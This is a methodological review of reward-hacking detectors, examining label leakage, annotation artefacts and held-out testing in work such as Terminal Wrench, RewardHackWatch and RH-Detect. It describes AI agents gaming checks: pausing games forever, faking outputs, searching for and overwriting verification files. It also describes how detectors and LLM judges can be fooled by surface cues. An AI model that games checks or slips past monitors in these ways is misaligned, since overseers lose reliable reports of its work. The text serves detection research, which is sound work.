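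The new version adds evidence about the rules. Akter and colleagues report how well the experts agreed on each category, with kappa ranging from 0.756 for objective misalignment to 0.902 for wireheading, so the experts were evidently sorting episodes into the same six categories that the detectors implement. The table defining the categories lists "detection indicators" for each one, and those for specification gaming include a high proxy reward with low true performance. An expert who worked from that table would have been applying the detector's rule by eye.

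Akter and colleagues also trained detectors on one family of environments and tested them on another. F1 fell from 0.79–0.82 to 0.64–0.72. The two detectors that use the true reward lost the least, 8 to 12%, which Akter and colleagues attribute to mechanisms that work in any environment. The smaller loss could also be explained by the panel of five experts who had defined a true objective for every environment, because this gave the two detectors a measure of the right answer even in a new environment. The exploitation detector, which relied on score ranges learned in other environments, lost 22%.

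Akter and colleagues found something similar when they applied the method to language models whose answers are scored by an automated judge. Here the stress test changes an answer's format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and checks whether the judge's score changes more than it does when the content changes. They built 450 examples of gaming that do not depend on format, such as invented citations and confident false claims. The stress test alone caught 11 to 18% of them, while a second component, which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, caught 67 to 71%. Human annotators had also verified which examples were gaming. The comparison is a little unfair to the stress test, which is designed for format tricks, but it suggests that most of the combined system's 71 to 75% detection rate on these examples depended on access to human judgments.

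The paper's headline figures for language models are 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall, but elsewhere it gives overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%. The higher pair matches the result for a single condition, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Test cases that the authors already had in mind

The team built three of the fifteen reinforcement-learning environments itself, to provoke particular hacks. Their names, Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge, closely match three of the detector categories. The paper does not report how many of the labelled episodes came from these three environments.

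To check the detectors outside these environments, Akter and colleagues ran them on three well-known incidents. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled to collect checkpoints and never finished. In Tetris, an agent paused the game forever to avoid losing. In a hide-and-seek simulation, agents exploited physics glitches. The detectors flagged the first two incidents and four of the five documented exploit types in the third. Akter and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the system generalises.

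But the 2025 version had already listed the boat race and the Tetris pause in its table of categories as examples of specification gaming, and physics glitches as an example of an exploitation pattern. The check confirms that the rules catch the examples that helped define them. This makes it useful as a regression test, but it provides very little evidence about whether the rules would catch an exploit that was not in the table.

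Their error analysis is more informative. Of the 50 missed hacks they examined, 26% were exploits outside the six categories. If that sample is typical, the detectors missed about 84 of the roughly 459 labelled hacks, and about 22 of those, or 5% of all labelled hacks, were missed because they were new. So either new exploits were rare in these environments, or experts thinking in six categories seldom labelled one as a hack. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the two have very different implications for using the detectors.

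Letting the detectors label some of the episodes themselves caused hacks to be counted as clean. In 18.3% of these self-labelled episodes, only one or two detectors fired, so the three-vote rule counted them as clean. Akter and colleagues reviewed 50 of these by hand and found that 24% were false alarms, 44% combined several kinds of hack, and 32% were hacks outside the categories, including agents that lost early on purpose to mislead a model of their play. If the 50 are typical, nearly 14% of the self-labelled episodes were hacks labelled as clean.

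### Hand-written patterns against a trained classifier

Most people who write detectors for coding agents begin with text patterns. *RewardHackWatch* (Aerosta, 2025), an open-source tool, combines patterns with a classifier made by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters. According to the project's page, it has 45 patterns that target known exploits, and users can add an LLM judge. The project tested its classifier on 5,391 trajectories from MALT, METR's dataset of agent runs. Its model card gives these F1 scores, all self-reported:

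| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.1% |
| Regex patterns | 4.9% |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 7.0% |
| Trained classifier | 89.7% |

Neither the card nor the project page specifies whether the "regex patterns" in the comparison are the tool's own 45 patterns or a simpler set written as a baseline. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that patterns written from known exploits fail on cases somebody else collected.

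The low base rate is a further reason for doubt. Hacks made up 3.6% of the data, so the test set of 1,077 trajectories contained about 39. A program that flagged every trajectory would catch all 39 and raise 1,038 false alarms, for an F1 of 2 × 39 / (39 + 1,077), or 7.0%. The word-count classifier got the same F1, and the patterns scored lower. The match could be a coincidence, but a badly set threshold would also produce it. According to the card, the project's own classifier finds almost nothing at the usual cut-off of 0.5 and needs one of 0.02. If nobody adjusted the word-count baseline in the same way, its low score reflects the threshold and doesn't measure how much information the words contain.

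The 89.7% is also uncertain because the test included only 39 hacks. Catching 35 of them, with four false alarms, reproduces the card's precision, recall and accuracy, and gives a 95% confidence interval for the recall of about 76% to 96%. The project page lists the same precision and F1 but a recall of 84.2%. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a precision of 89.7% and a recall of 84.2% would give an F1 of 86.9%.

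*RewardHackWatch* used 80% of the trajectories for training and 20% for testing, and reports a mean F1 of 87.4% over five cross-validation folds. The card does not specify whether runs of the same task were kept in the same split. If they were not, the classifier could have learned to recognise tasks on which agents often hack. The card also does not mention a separate validation set, so the threshold of 0.02 may have been chosen using the test data.

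The card's example code cuts off every input after 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Agent trajectories are often far longer. If the project shortened MALT trajectories this way, the classifier scored many runs on their opening alone, possibly before the agent had hacked anything. The classifier would then be close to a partial-input baseline, and a high score would be a reason to look for a dataset artefact. A simple test would be to remove everything after the hack begins, or everything before it, and score the classifier again.

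The card reports an F1 of 0% for exploits that use `unittest.mock`, and attributes the score to a shortage of examples. `unittest.mock` is a Python library that replaces parts of a program with stand-ins during testing.

### Features proposed by software

Software that proposes features automatically can make the same mistakes as a person. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, for example, proposed features used the round index and training-set means. A round index records when something happened, so if outcomes differ between early and late rounds, it will predict them without describing anything the agents did. A training-set mean depends on other cases as well as the one being judged, and if it averages outcomes, it brings those other cases' labels into the feature.

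A detector of reward hacking could easily end up with features like these if a team collected its clean runs one week and its hacks the next. A program would discover that the run number separates the two groups faster than a person would, and a person might hesitate to write "run number above 500" into a detector.

Automation also increases the number of features tried. With 10,000 useless features and 40 cases, the bound on the gain from picking the best one is 34 points, compared with 27 for the 200 reversible features in the earlier example. But software can log every feature it considers and run on a machine without access to the test set, and both are hard to guarantee with a person who has been reading trajectories for a month.

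### Rules that are correct by definition and wrong about the run

The closest thing to an audit of hand-written trace rules covers behaviours other than reward hacking. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) examined their own rules for whether an agent checked a tool's output and whether a mistake in that output affected its answer. Eight models solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that gave a slightly wrong result 15% of the time. The experimenters recorded both the true and the corrupted result, so they could follow what each model did with the corrupted one.

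Their verification rule records a check when the agent sends the calculator the same expression again. Their propagation rule searches the next 30 steps for the wrong and right values and classifies the error as used, replaced, or without evidence of either. Other rules compare the final answer with the solution and look for silent replacements, in which the agent neither repeats the calculation nor uses any of 19 phrases that suggest it noticed a problem.

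In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6. The rules correctly recorded that the error did not spread and that there was no second call. Someone who read only the verification label would still misunderstand how the model dealt with the error. Silent replacements like this one made up between 10% and 85% of the errors whose outcome the rule could determine, depending on the model.

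The verification rule also made the opposite mistake. When a model got stuck in a loop, the rule counted each repeated call as a check. One of the authors reviewed 81 traces by hand and agreed with the rule on 67 of them, or 83%. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the rule found verification where the reviewer found none. Because the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81 traces, a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed on 93%. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

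A second task used a small chemistry database that sometimes returned the wrong energy for a molecule. The models could not work out the right value themselves, and they used the wrong one in 681 of 702 decidable cases. In arithmetic, three of them had checked the calculator by repeating a faulty calculation 41 to 70% of the time, but none did so in chemistry. How often the same rule fired with the same calculator therefore depended heavily on the task. In a reward-hacking detector, how often a feature such as "runs the tests again before submitting" fires could easily depend on the task too.

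Differences in run length can also distort comparisons. Each calculator call had the same chance of going wrong, so a model that struggled and made many calls encountered more errors. For one model, comparing runs with and without an error suggested that errors reduced accuracy by about 26 points. When Adeniji and colleagues compared runs only by whether the first call was faulty, the difference was 8.4 points. Counts of suspicious commands would have the same problem, because longer runs contain more commands of almost every kind.

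After a first review exposed gaps in the propagation rule, Adeniji and colleagues revised the rule and scored it again on the same traces. Agreement on whether an error was relevant to the answer rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18, which they call an upper bound. Some of the gain is surely real, since the new rule can follow a value through a compound expression and the old one could not, but testing on the same traces cannot show how much of the gain would carry over to other traces.

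Two annotators who could not see any labels later judged 40 randomly chosen traces and 60 errors. The silent-replacement rule, which relies on the revised propagation rule, had a precision of 75 to 87% and a recall of 50 to 71% against their judgments. Its list of phrases also causes mistakes, so the drop from 100% is not an estimate of the leak. The first reviewer had chosen the traces, could see the automatic labels, and confirmed all of a trace's labels in one step for 67 of 90 traces. The blind annotators agreed with each other about verification no better than the rule had agreed with the first reviewer, probably in part because "verified" is vague, which blinding cannot fix.

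### Looking for the case that breaks the rule

An author can also look for a case where a promising signal should fail. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post about a small language model that plays the word-guessing game Wordle, tests whether logs from a trusted model can reveal that a new model is reward hacking before anyone runs the new model. The flawed reward gave more for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A new model counted as a hacker if this reward rose while its true score, which was higher when it solved games quickly, fell below that of the shared starting model.

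Seven attempts to train a reward-hacking model by reinforcement learning failed. The author then trained models to imitate a script that collected the flawed reward, and tested three of the resulting hackers. The first candidate signal was the effective sample size, the share of 2,000 logged games that remain informative about the new model. It is low when the new model plays very differently from the trusted one. All three hackers scored 0.00, while two harmless models scored 0.64 and 0.48.

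The detector had been perfect up to this stage, and the author then tested two more models. One had become worse on both rewards, and its value was 0.12, above the reliability threshold of 0.05 chosen in advance. The other had simply become better at Wordle, but its value was 0.03, below the threshold, so the author gave up using the signal as an alarm. A threshold of 0.02 would still have separated the three hackers from the other four models, but the author declined to change it after seeing the results.

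The post also retracts its earlier labeling of one model as a hacker. The model had qualified because its true score fell by 0.051, but two repeats of the same training recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The original comparison was noisy because it had accidentally given different models different secret words, and this model had passed by luck. Selection error can therefore affect the test cases as well as the features when someone tries several ways of making a hacker and keeps whichever one qualifies.

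A further experiment tested whether signals of this kind detect hacking or only a change in behaviour. The author adjusted a harmless model until it was about as far from the trusted model as one hacking model was, then compared the harmless and hacking models on six signals. Three signals separated them perfectly. However, none of the six met a criterion fixed in advance, which required a signal to follow the gap between the flawed and true rewards more closely than it followed distance from the trusted model.

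One other signal, the share of a model's guesses that the trusted model would almost never make, held up across the models tested. It was at most 0.05 for harmless models, 0.12 for the model that had become worse, and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. The author calls it a candidate pattern and not a detector, because two kinds of model that could make it fail have not been built: a hacker that makes only ordinary guesses and a harmless model with unusual word choices. It may be impossible to build either.

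The post's data give two more reasons for caution. The model with the withdrawn label also had a value of 0.12, although its true score had hardly changed. All the hackers also learned from versions of one script, which kept the game going by avoiding words that might be the answer. The trusted model had learned to prefer such words, so the signal may partly reflect the script's word choices.

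## Experiments that remove a suspected leak

The most promising signal in the Wordle experiment may partly reflect one script's word choices. A researcher can test such a suspicion by identifying the cue, changing the test cases so that the cue is missing or misleading, and measuring how the detector's score changes. Even an outsider can do this with only the finished detector and its test cases, without knowing what the detector's author had read or when.

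In the invented example, 80 of 100 hacks and none of 100 clean runs took place in the folder `run_b`. A researcher can isolate this cue by giving a classifier only the folder name. The classifier gets an AUROC of 0.90, so the name alone could produce a high score. The researcher can remove the cue by deleting the name from every trajectory and scoring the original detector again. The researcher can also reverse the cue by changing the names so that 80 of the clean runs and none of the hacks appear to come from `run_b`. A detector that relied only on the name would then have an AUROC of 0.10, while one that ignored it would score the same as before.

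These tests can give different answers about the same cue. The folder name may predict the labels well even though the detector never uses it. Deleting the name may also have no effect on a detector that does use it, if all the hacks happened in the same week and the dates are still in the logs.

### Classifiers that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a simple classifier that sees only part of the input, which isolates a cue or a group of cues. The method became well known through work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018)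 trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen, but the classifier chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers' shortcuts left patterns that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were strong signs of a contradiction, although few hypotheses contained them. Hypotheses that followed from the premise often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because they included an example that turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Each hypothesis was correct, so checking them one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

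Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models on the cases their classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy was 86.5% on the full test set but 72.7% on these harder cases, and the other two fell by about as much. All three were still far better than chance, so the artefacts had inflated their scores but did not explain all of their accuracy.

Using language models to write the examples doesn't solve this. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artefacts in text from language models. Classifiers that learned these artefacts from one model's text did better on other models' text than on text by people. Collections of reward hacks from two different language models may therefore share artefacts, which would make a good score on both weaker evidence than it seems.

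A high partial-input score shows that a detector could use an artefact, but not that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They did not change the sentence containing the artefact, but edited another part of the example so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the artefact would have kept giving the old label. Across 600 edited examples, a model given the full input labelled 75% to 90% correctly for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the eighth.

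A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of leaks either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A classifier that saw only one sentence could not beat chance, but one that saw both could score perfectly without understanding either. They found a milder case in the real SNLI data, where giving a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6% and solved 15% of the cases it had missed.

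For a detector of reward hacking, the partial input could be the task description, the first few actions, or the length of the trajectory. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) checks length by comparing the numbers of characters, words and sentences in hacks and clean responses. It concludes that its detector uses more than simple properties of the text. But these counts wouldn't reveal a difference in wording, which was the problem in *Terminal Wrench*.

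### The instruction behind every hack in Terminal Wrench

The final dataset from Bercovich and colleagues contains 6,289 runs in which the agent was told to look for ways past the automatic checks. Of these, 3,632 were hacks, 1,216 were honest solutions, and 1,441 earned no reward. They compared the hacks with 2,352 clean runs, in which the agent had no such instruction.

Belenky and colleagues measured how much this difference reveals. They gave a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, only the first two actions of each trajectory. Its AUROC was about 0.97, because the instruction was still visible at the start of the hacks. An LLM judge that read whole trajectories in the same condition scored 0.968. The judge may have used better evidence than the classifier did, but its score can't show this, since counting words in the first two actions was enough to match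 it.

Bercovich and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and made two altered versions of every hack. For the sanitised version, they deleted the instruction and had a language model rewrite the agent's messages to remove explicit references to hacking. For the stripped version, they blanked out the agent's messages. Both versions kept the commands and their outputs. The table gives the judge's results for each version, including its average suspicion score from 0 to 1.

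| Version of the hacks | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Mean suspicion, hacks | Mean suspicion, clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Sanitised | 0.947 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Stripped | 0.917 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The last column doesn't change because Bercovich and colleagues altered only the hacks and reused the same scores for the clean runs. This may not matter much for a judge that wasn't trained on the dataset, but it creates a new artefact for a trained detector. In the stripped condition, missing commentary is enough to identify a hack. In the sanitised condition, a language model has rewritten the prose in every hack but, according to the dataset's description, in none of the clean runs.

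Gururangan and colleagues had warned about this kind of side effect. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word then appears mostly under the other two labels, and a classifier can use it to rule out a contradiction.

### Cleaning up after the sanitising

For their training and test data, Belenky and colleagues started from the sanitised hacks and left out the originals. In some sanitised hacks, the agent still mentioned its assignment, for example by calling itself an authorised "Red Team QA Agent". The researchers searched for such mentions with a short list of text patterns and a prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 sanitised hacks (34%), but only 2 of the 2,378 runs in which the agent had received the instruction and not hacked. Removing the flagged runs left 2,386 hacks, 2,376 instructed runs without a hack and 2,352 runs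 without the instruction.

The cleaning rules are also hand-written and depend on fine distinctions. The prompt tells Claude to flag "I was instructed to find bypasses" but to ignore "I will search for a bypass", since an agent could write that without any instruction. The patterns include "QA Agent" and "adversarially test". An agent would have stayed in the dataset if it described its assignment in words that neither the patterns nor the prompt covered.

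Nobody checked a random sample by hand to measure how often this happened. Belenky and colleagues calibrated the prompt on the instructed runs without a hack. They assumed that agents in these runs would rarely mention the assignment, so most flags would be false alarms, and they acknowledge that they did not verify this. But they also describe the same runs as having visible adversarial context in the agents' reasoning. Both can be true if the agents discussed bypasses without mentioning that someone had asked for them. But if many agents did mention the assignment, the cleaning removed such mentions from the hacks and left them in the clean runs. A mention of the assignment would then have become a sign of a clean run, much as the word "no" predicted the label in Gururangan and colleagues' example.

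A quick check would be to run the bag-of-words classifier on the first two actions of the cleaned trajectories. An AUROC near 0.5 would show that the most obvious cue was gone, while one near 0.9 would show that the cleaning had failed. Belenky and colleagues report this baseline only for the original hacks.

### What the encoder lost without the reasoning

Belenky and colleagues trained their small encoder on the cleaned data. They split the data by task so that the encoder could not score well by recognising tasks it had seen before, but the instruction prompted the hacks in every part of the split. They then removed the agent's written reasoning from every run, first only at test time and later in training too.

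| What the encoder read | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories in training and testing | 0.9467 | 0.83 |
| Full trajectories in training, no reasoning in testing | 0.6213 | 0.09 |
| No reasoning in training or testing | 0.7631 | 0.23 |

The AUROC dropped to 0.6213 because the encoder lost information and also had to judge a kind of text it had never seen in training. Retraining without the reasoning removes the second cause, so 0.7631 is the better estimate of how much this encoder can learn from commands and outputs alone. By that measure, the reasoning added about 0.18 to the AUROC.

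This 0.18 can't be read as the size of the leak, because stripping the reasoning removes genuine evidence along with any leaks. An agent may write that it will fake the output because the real computation is too hard, which is genuine evidence that a monitor could also see in use. Two kinds of leak are also possible. The agent may mention the assignment in words that the cleaning missed, and the prose in the hacks may have a recognisable style because a language model rewrote it. One way to test for the style would be to have the same language model rewrite the clean runs and check whether the encoder then scores them as more suspicious. Belenky and colleagues don't report such a test.

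The effect of stripping also depends on the detector, so the drop in performance can't be taken as the amount of leakage in the data. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their transcripts, one judge's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but a smaller model's rose from 0.779 to 0.849.

The retrained encoder seems to have picked up sensible cues from the commands. The hacks it caught often contained searches for files with "check" or "verify" in their names, while the ones it missed consisted mostly of ordinary file browsing. It did about as well when Belenky and colleagues compared hacks only with clean runs of the same task, so it wasn't just learning which tasks are easy to hack. However, an agent instructed to get past the checks has an obvious reason to look for them first. An agent that hacks only after failing to solve the task may search later or not at all, which would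 weaken this cue in practice.

The encoder's input contains markers that separate commands from observations, and these could have differed between hacks and clean runs. Removing, shuffling or standardising the markers lowered the AUROC by at most 0.005, so the encoder's performance depends little on them. Rewording an agent's reasoning, however, caused the encoder to miss some hacks, which is consistent with its reliance on that text.

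### How far knowing about the instruction would get a detector

Every hack in the cleaned data came from an agent that had received the instruction. A detector that gave all instructed runs the same high score and all other runs the same low score would therefore separate the hacks from the runs without the instruction with an AUROC of 1.0.

Belenky and colleagues used a harder test set, with 223 hacks, 248 instructed runs without a hack, and 219 runs without the instruction. The imaginary detector ranks each hack above all 219 uninstructed runs. It gives the hack and the 248 instructed runs the same score, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. Its AUROC on the full test set is therefore

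(219 + 0.5 × 248) / 467 ≈ 0.73.

This is well above chance for a detector that cannot recognise a single hack.

The real encoder could easily have learned the same thing, because its training compares trajectories on whether the prompt told the agent to hack, whether the agent hacked, and the reward. The target distance between two trajectories is proportional to the number of these facts on which they differ. A hack and an honest solution by an instructed agent differ on one fact, while a hack and a run without the instruction differ on two. The encoder therefore learned to place hacks twice as far from uninstructed runs as from instructed agents' honest solutions, although a monitor would need to separate hacks from both.

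The detector's results show that it learned more than this. Its AUROC was 0.9467 on the full test set and 0.9650 against the 219 uninstructed runs alone. The full-set AUROC is an average over all pairs, so the AUROC against the 248 instructed runs must be (467 × 0.9467 − 219 × 0.9650) / 248, or about 0.93. A detector that picked up only the instruction would score 0.5 on the pairs with instructed runs.

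Part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.93 may come from the reward. Every hack earned a reward, but about half of the instructed runs without a hack did not. The table adds a second imaginary detector, which uses both the instruction and the reward. Its score depends on the assumption that failed runs are as common in the test set as in the cleaned data as a whole.

| What the detector knows | AUROC against uninstructed runs | AUROC against instructed runs without a hack | AUROC on the full test set |
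|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the agent received the instruction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The instruction and the reward | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Belenky and colleagues' encoder | 0.965 | 0.93 | 0.947 |

A monitor may well have access to whether a run earned a reward, so it can legitimately use this information. But the reward alone can't distinguish a hack from an honest success, which is the harder part of the task. The encoder must have had some ability to do this, because even if it ranked every hack above every failed run, it would need an AUROC of about 0.86 against the honest solutions of instructed agents to reach 0.93 overall.

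The encoder could have reached 0.86 by recognising hacks, but it could also have used other differences in the data, such as the rewritten prose or which model produced the run. In the full dataset, before any cleaning, Bercovich and colleagues counted 1,216 honest solutions by instructed agents. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of these (84%) but only 31% of the hacks. A detector that recognised Claude's writing and treated it as a sign of honesty would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on these pairs. Belenky and colleagues list the use of only three agent models as a limitation, but they don't report the encoder's AUROC for each. If it stayed near 0.86 within Claude's runs alone, the model's identity could not explain the result.

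### The runs missing from the judge's test

Belenky and colleagues also compared their encoder with an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, using the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had released. They left out the 248 instructed runs without a hack, leaving 223 hacks and 219 uninstructed runs. The judge's AUROC was 0.9510 and the encoder's was 0.9650. The imaginary detector that detects only the instruction would get a perfect score on this test.

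They left out the instructed runs without a hack, for which the judge's median suspicion was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the uninstructed ones. In their view, the judge was right to flag the adversarial context in the agents' reasoning, so counting these runs as clean would have wrongly penalized it. Leaving them out also kept the results comparable with those of Bercovich and colleagues, who had used only uninstructed runs as clean cases.

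A less favourable explanation for the median of 0.94 is that the judge responds to signs of the assignment whether or not the agent goes on to hack. Its task was to find hacks, and by the dataset's labels these runs contained none. Only these 248 runs could reveal the problem, because no other clean runs in the test set came from agents that received the instruction. If the judge could not tell them from hacks at all, its AUROC on the full test set would be (219 × 0.9510 + 0.5 × 248) / 467, or about 0.71.

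The judge may also have noticed hacks that failed. Belenky and colleagues say that all of these agents refused to hack, but Bercovich and colleagues separate the runs that earned no reward from the honest solutions and call them "no-reward attempts". Some of these agents probably tried to get past the checks and failed. Such a run is not a hack if the definition requires a high score, but many people would want a monitor to flag it.

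The median alone doesn't show which explanation is right. In the cleaned data, 1,212 of the 2,376 instructed runs without a hack, slightly more than half, earned no reward. The median could therefore be 0.94 even if the judge had given every honest solution a low score. Separate medians for the failed runs and the honest solutions would show whether the judge reacts to the instruction or to attempted hacks. Belenky and colleagues could presumably calculate them from scores they already have.

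They used the same reduced test set to check whether the encoder and the judge rely on the same evidence. For each trajectory, they deleted the action that mattered most to the encoder's score and rescored the trajectory with both detectors. As a control, they repeated this with a randomly chosen action. The encoder's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.916 without its most important action, and to 0.962 without a random one. The judge's AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.939 without the encoder's most important action, and to 0.943 without a random one.

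Belenky and colleagues conclude that the two detectors rely on the same signal. The evidence is strong for the encoder, whose scores determined which actions to delete, but thin for the judge. The judge's extra loss compared with random deletion was 0.005 when one action was deleted, 0.019 when two were, and zero when five were. Even if the detectors do share a signal, it could be a trace of the instruction, because every hack in this test set came from an instructed agent and no clean run did.

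### Removing, shuffling and reversing the same cue

A more complete set of controls comes from research on reward models, which score a language model's responses in place of a person. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learned to get high scores from a reward model without being helpful. The Auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses.

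Not everything the Hacker wrote was an exploit, so they needed a rule for choosing the Auditor's training examples. They wrote a formula:

S = (1 − C) × G

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's response exceeds the reward for a response that people had preferred. Each prompt in the data comes with a preferred and a rejected response, and the change in activations from the rejected response to the preferred one gives a "preference direction". C measures how closely the change from the rejected response to the Hacker's response follows this direction. It is 1 when the two directions are the same and falls as they diverge. S is therefore high when the Hacker's response earns a higher reward than the preferred one but C is low.

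This formula is a hand-engineered feature, although Beigi and colleagues used it to select training examples and not as an input to the detector. They worried that the Auditor might have learned the preference direction instead of how to recognise exploits. So they measured how well the direction alone detects exploits, retrained the Auditor with the direction removed from the formula or shuffled, and built a test set in which the direction was misleading because good responses had low values of C and exploits had high ones. The AUROCs below are averages over three kinds of exploit: flattering the user, padding answers and cheating on coding tests.

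| Condition | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cue alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, examples chosen by C only | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor, cue removed (G only) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor, cue shuffled | 0.66 | not reported |
| Auditor, full formula | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Removing the cue lowered the AUROC by only 0.04, but the removal was incomplete. The good examples in the Auditor's training data were the preferred responses, for which C is exactly 1 by definition. The Auditor could therefore still have learned the preference direction from these examples, even when the choice of exploits did not depend on that direction.

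Reversing the cue doesn't have this weakness. An Auditor that relied mainly on the preference direction would have done badly on the reversed test, however it had learned the direction. The cue alone fell below chance on that test, but the full Auditor lost only 0.03. The version trained without C in the formula lost 0.04, so the reversed test is probably a little harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. This is good evidence that the preference direction doesn't explain the Auditor's performance.

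Shuffling the cue overstates its importance here, because the shuffled formula not only withholds information but also fills the training data with badly chosen examples. Shuffling lowered the AUROC by 0.16, to 0.66, while an Auditor trained with no formula at all scored 0.74. Used alone, this control would suggest that the cue matters four times as much as the removal test suggests.

The Auditor may have learned to recognise the Hacker's writing, because the good responses in training came from an existing dataset and the exploits came from the Hacker. Beigi and colleagues drew the prompts for both groups from the same distribution, but this only rules out a difference in the questions. The score of 0.74 without a formula is consistent with the Auditor recognising the source, since it presumably had little else to learn from. Beigi and colleagues could test for this by adding honest responses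 from the language model that the Hacker started from.

### Balancing a cue instead of deleting it

Beigi and colleagues knew to test the preference direction because they had written it into their own formula. Most artefacts are harder to guess. Feng and colleagues describe partial-input baselines as a form of hypothesis testing, in which someone has to think of a way to cheat before checking for it, and they consider it infeasible to list every way. Passing ten such tests rules out ten cues but gives little evidence about any others, particularly if the person who chose the tests also wrote the detector's features and overlooked the same cues both times.

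Deleting a suspected cue also removes useful evidence. An agent's statement that it plans to overwrite the checking function is a sign of hacking that a monitor will often have access to in deployment, so a test without it underestimates the detector. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing artefacts across the labels instead of eliminating them. If the word "no" appears equally often under all three labels, it no longer helps predict the label, and the sentences stay intact.

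*Terminal Wrench* already contains most of the data this experiment would need. Comparing the hacks only with honest solutions by agents that received the same instruction makes the instruction useless as a cue, and no reasoning has to be deleted. The hacks and the honest solutions would have to go through the same rewriting, or none, and each model would need a separate comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only 38 honest solutions under the instruction, so its results would be imprecise, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced enough, with 1,027 honest solutions and 1,119 hacks. Balancing a cue requires someone to identify it first, whereas a test on data that other people collected changes many cues at once, including some that nobody has identified.

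## Tests on sources and exploit types the detector has not seen

The choice of held-out data determines how many cues change between training and testing. A random split changes almost none. Holding out everything one research group produced can change the tasks, the file formats and the labelling rule all at once.

| Held out | Leak it blocks | Leak it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Memorising individual trajectories | The same prompts, tasks, exploits and artefacts on both sides |
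| Prompts | Recognising a prompt and recalling its label | Reworded prompts, and other prompts for the same task |
| Tasks | Learning which tasks agents tend to hack | The same exploits, instructions and labelling rule |
| Exploit families | Features fitted to one known way of hacking | Artefacts of the way people made the examples |
| Dataset sources | One dataset's formats, templates and labelling rule | Exploits and habits that several datasets share |
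| Authors | One person's idea of reward hacking, in both the features and the test cases | Ideas that most of the field shares |

A dataset can contain many exploit families, each of which can also occur in other datasets, so a test on new tasks or a new dataset may contain only familiar exploits. Belenky and colleagues, for example, held out whole tasks of *Terminal Wrench*, but the same instruction had prompted the hacks in both the training and test sets.

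Every row also relies on the feature writer not having read the held-out cases. This matters less for fine-tuned language models, which have no hand-written features. Most published held-out tests are of these models or of probes.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The largest test of this kind is in *RH-Detect*. Quan and colleagues used six of its eleven public datasets, the open-ended ones they had when they began. After they removed very long transcripts, 5,021 cases remained. An open-ended case is a prompt and a free-form response, which may be a long run with tools.

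The biggest of the six is School of Reward Hacks, a set of short writing and coding tasks whose prompts state a flawed scoring method. One task asks for a recommendation letter and scores it partly on how many positive words it contains, so a model can hack it by piling on superlatives. Nearly every prompt has both a hack and an honest answer. The second biggest, by Jozdien, contains hacks and benign answers to code problems and literary questions. TRACE is the set of coding sessions that Deshpande and colleagues had Claude write from a catalogue, and MALT is METR's collection of agent runs. The arithmetic game comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models learn to hack. The smallest, the Matonski prompts, has 50 computing problems in which the model can copy the expected answers from a file.

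Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, to read a case and answer YES (a hack) or NO. The detector's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They trained it on five datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set once. They did not use the held-out dataset to choose thresholds or checkpoints.

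They also computed a hash from each prompt's exact text and checked that no hash occurred in both training and test data. This catches identical prompts but not reworded ones, because changing one comma changes the hash. They acknowledge this limit and that Qwen may have seen some of the public datasets in its original training.

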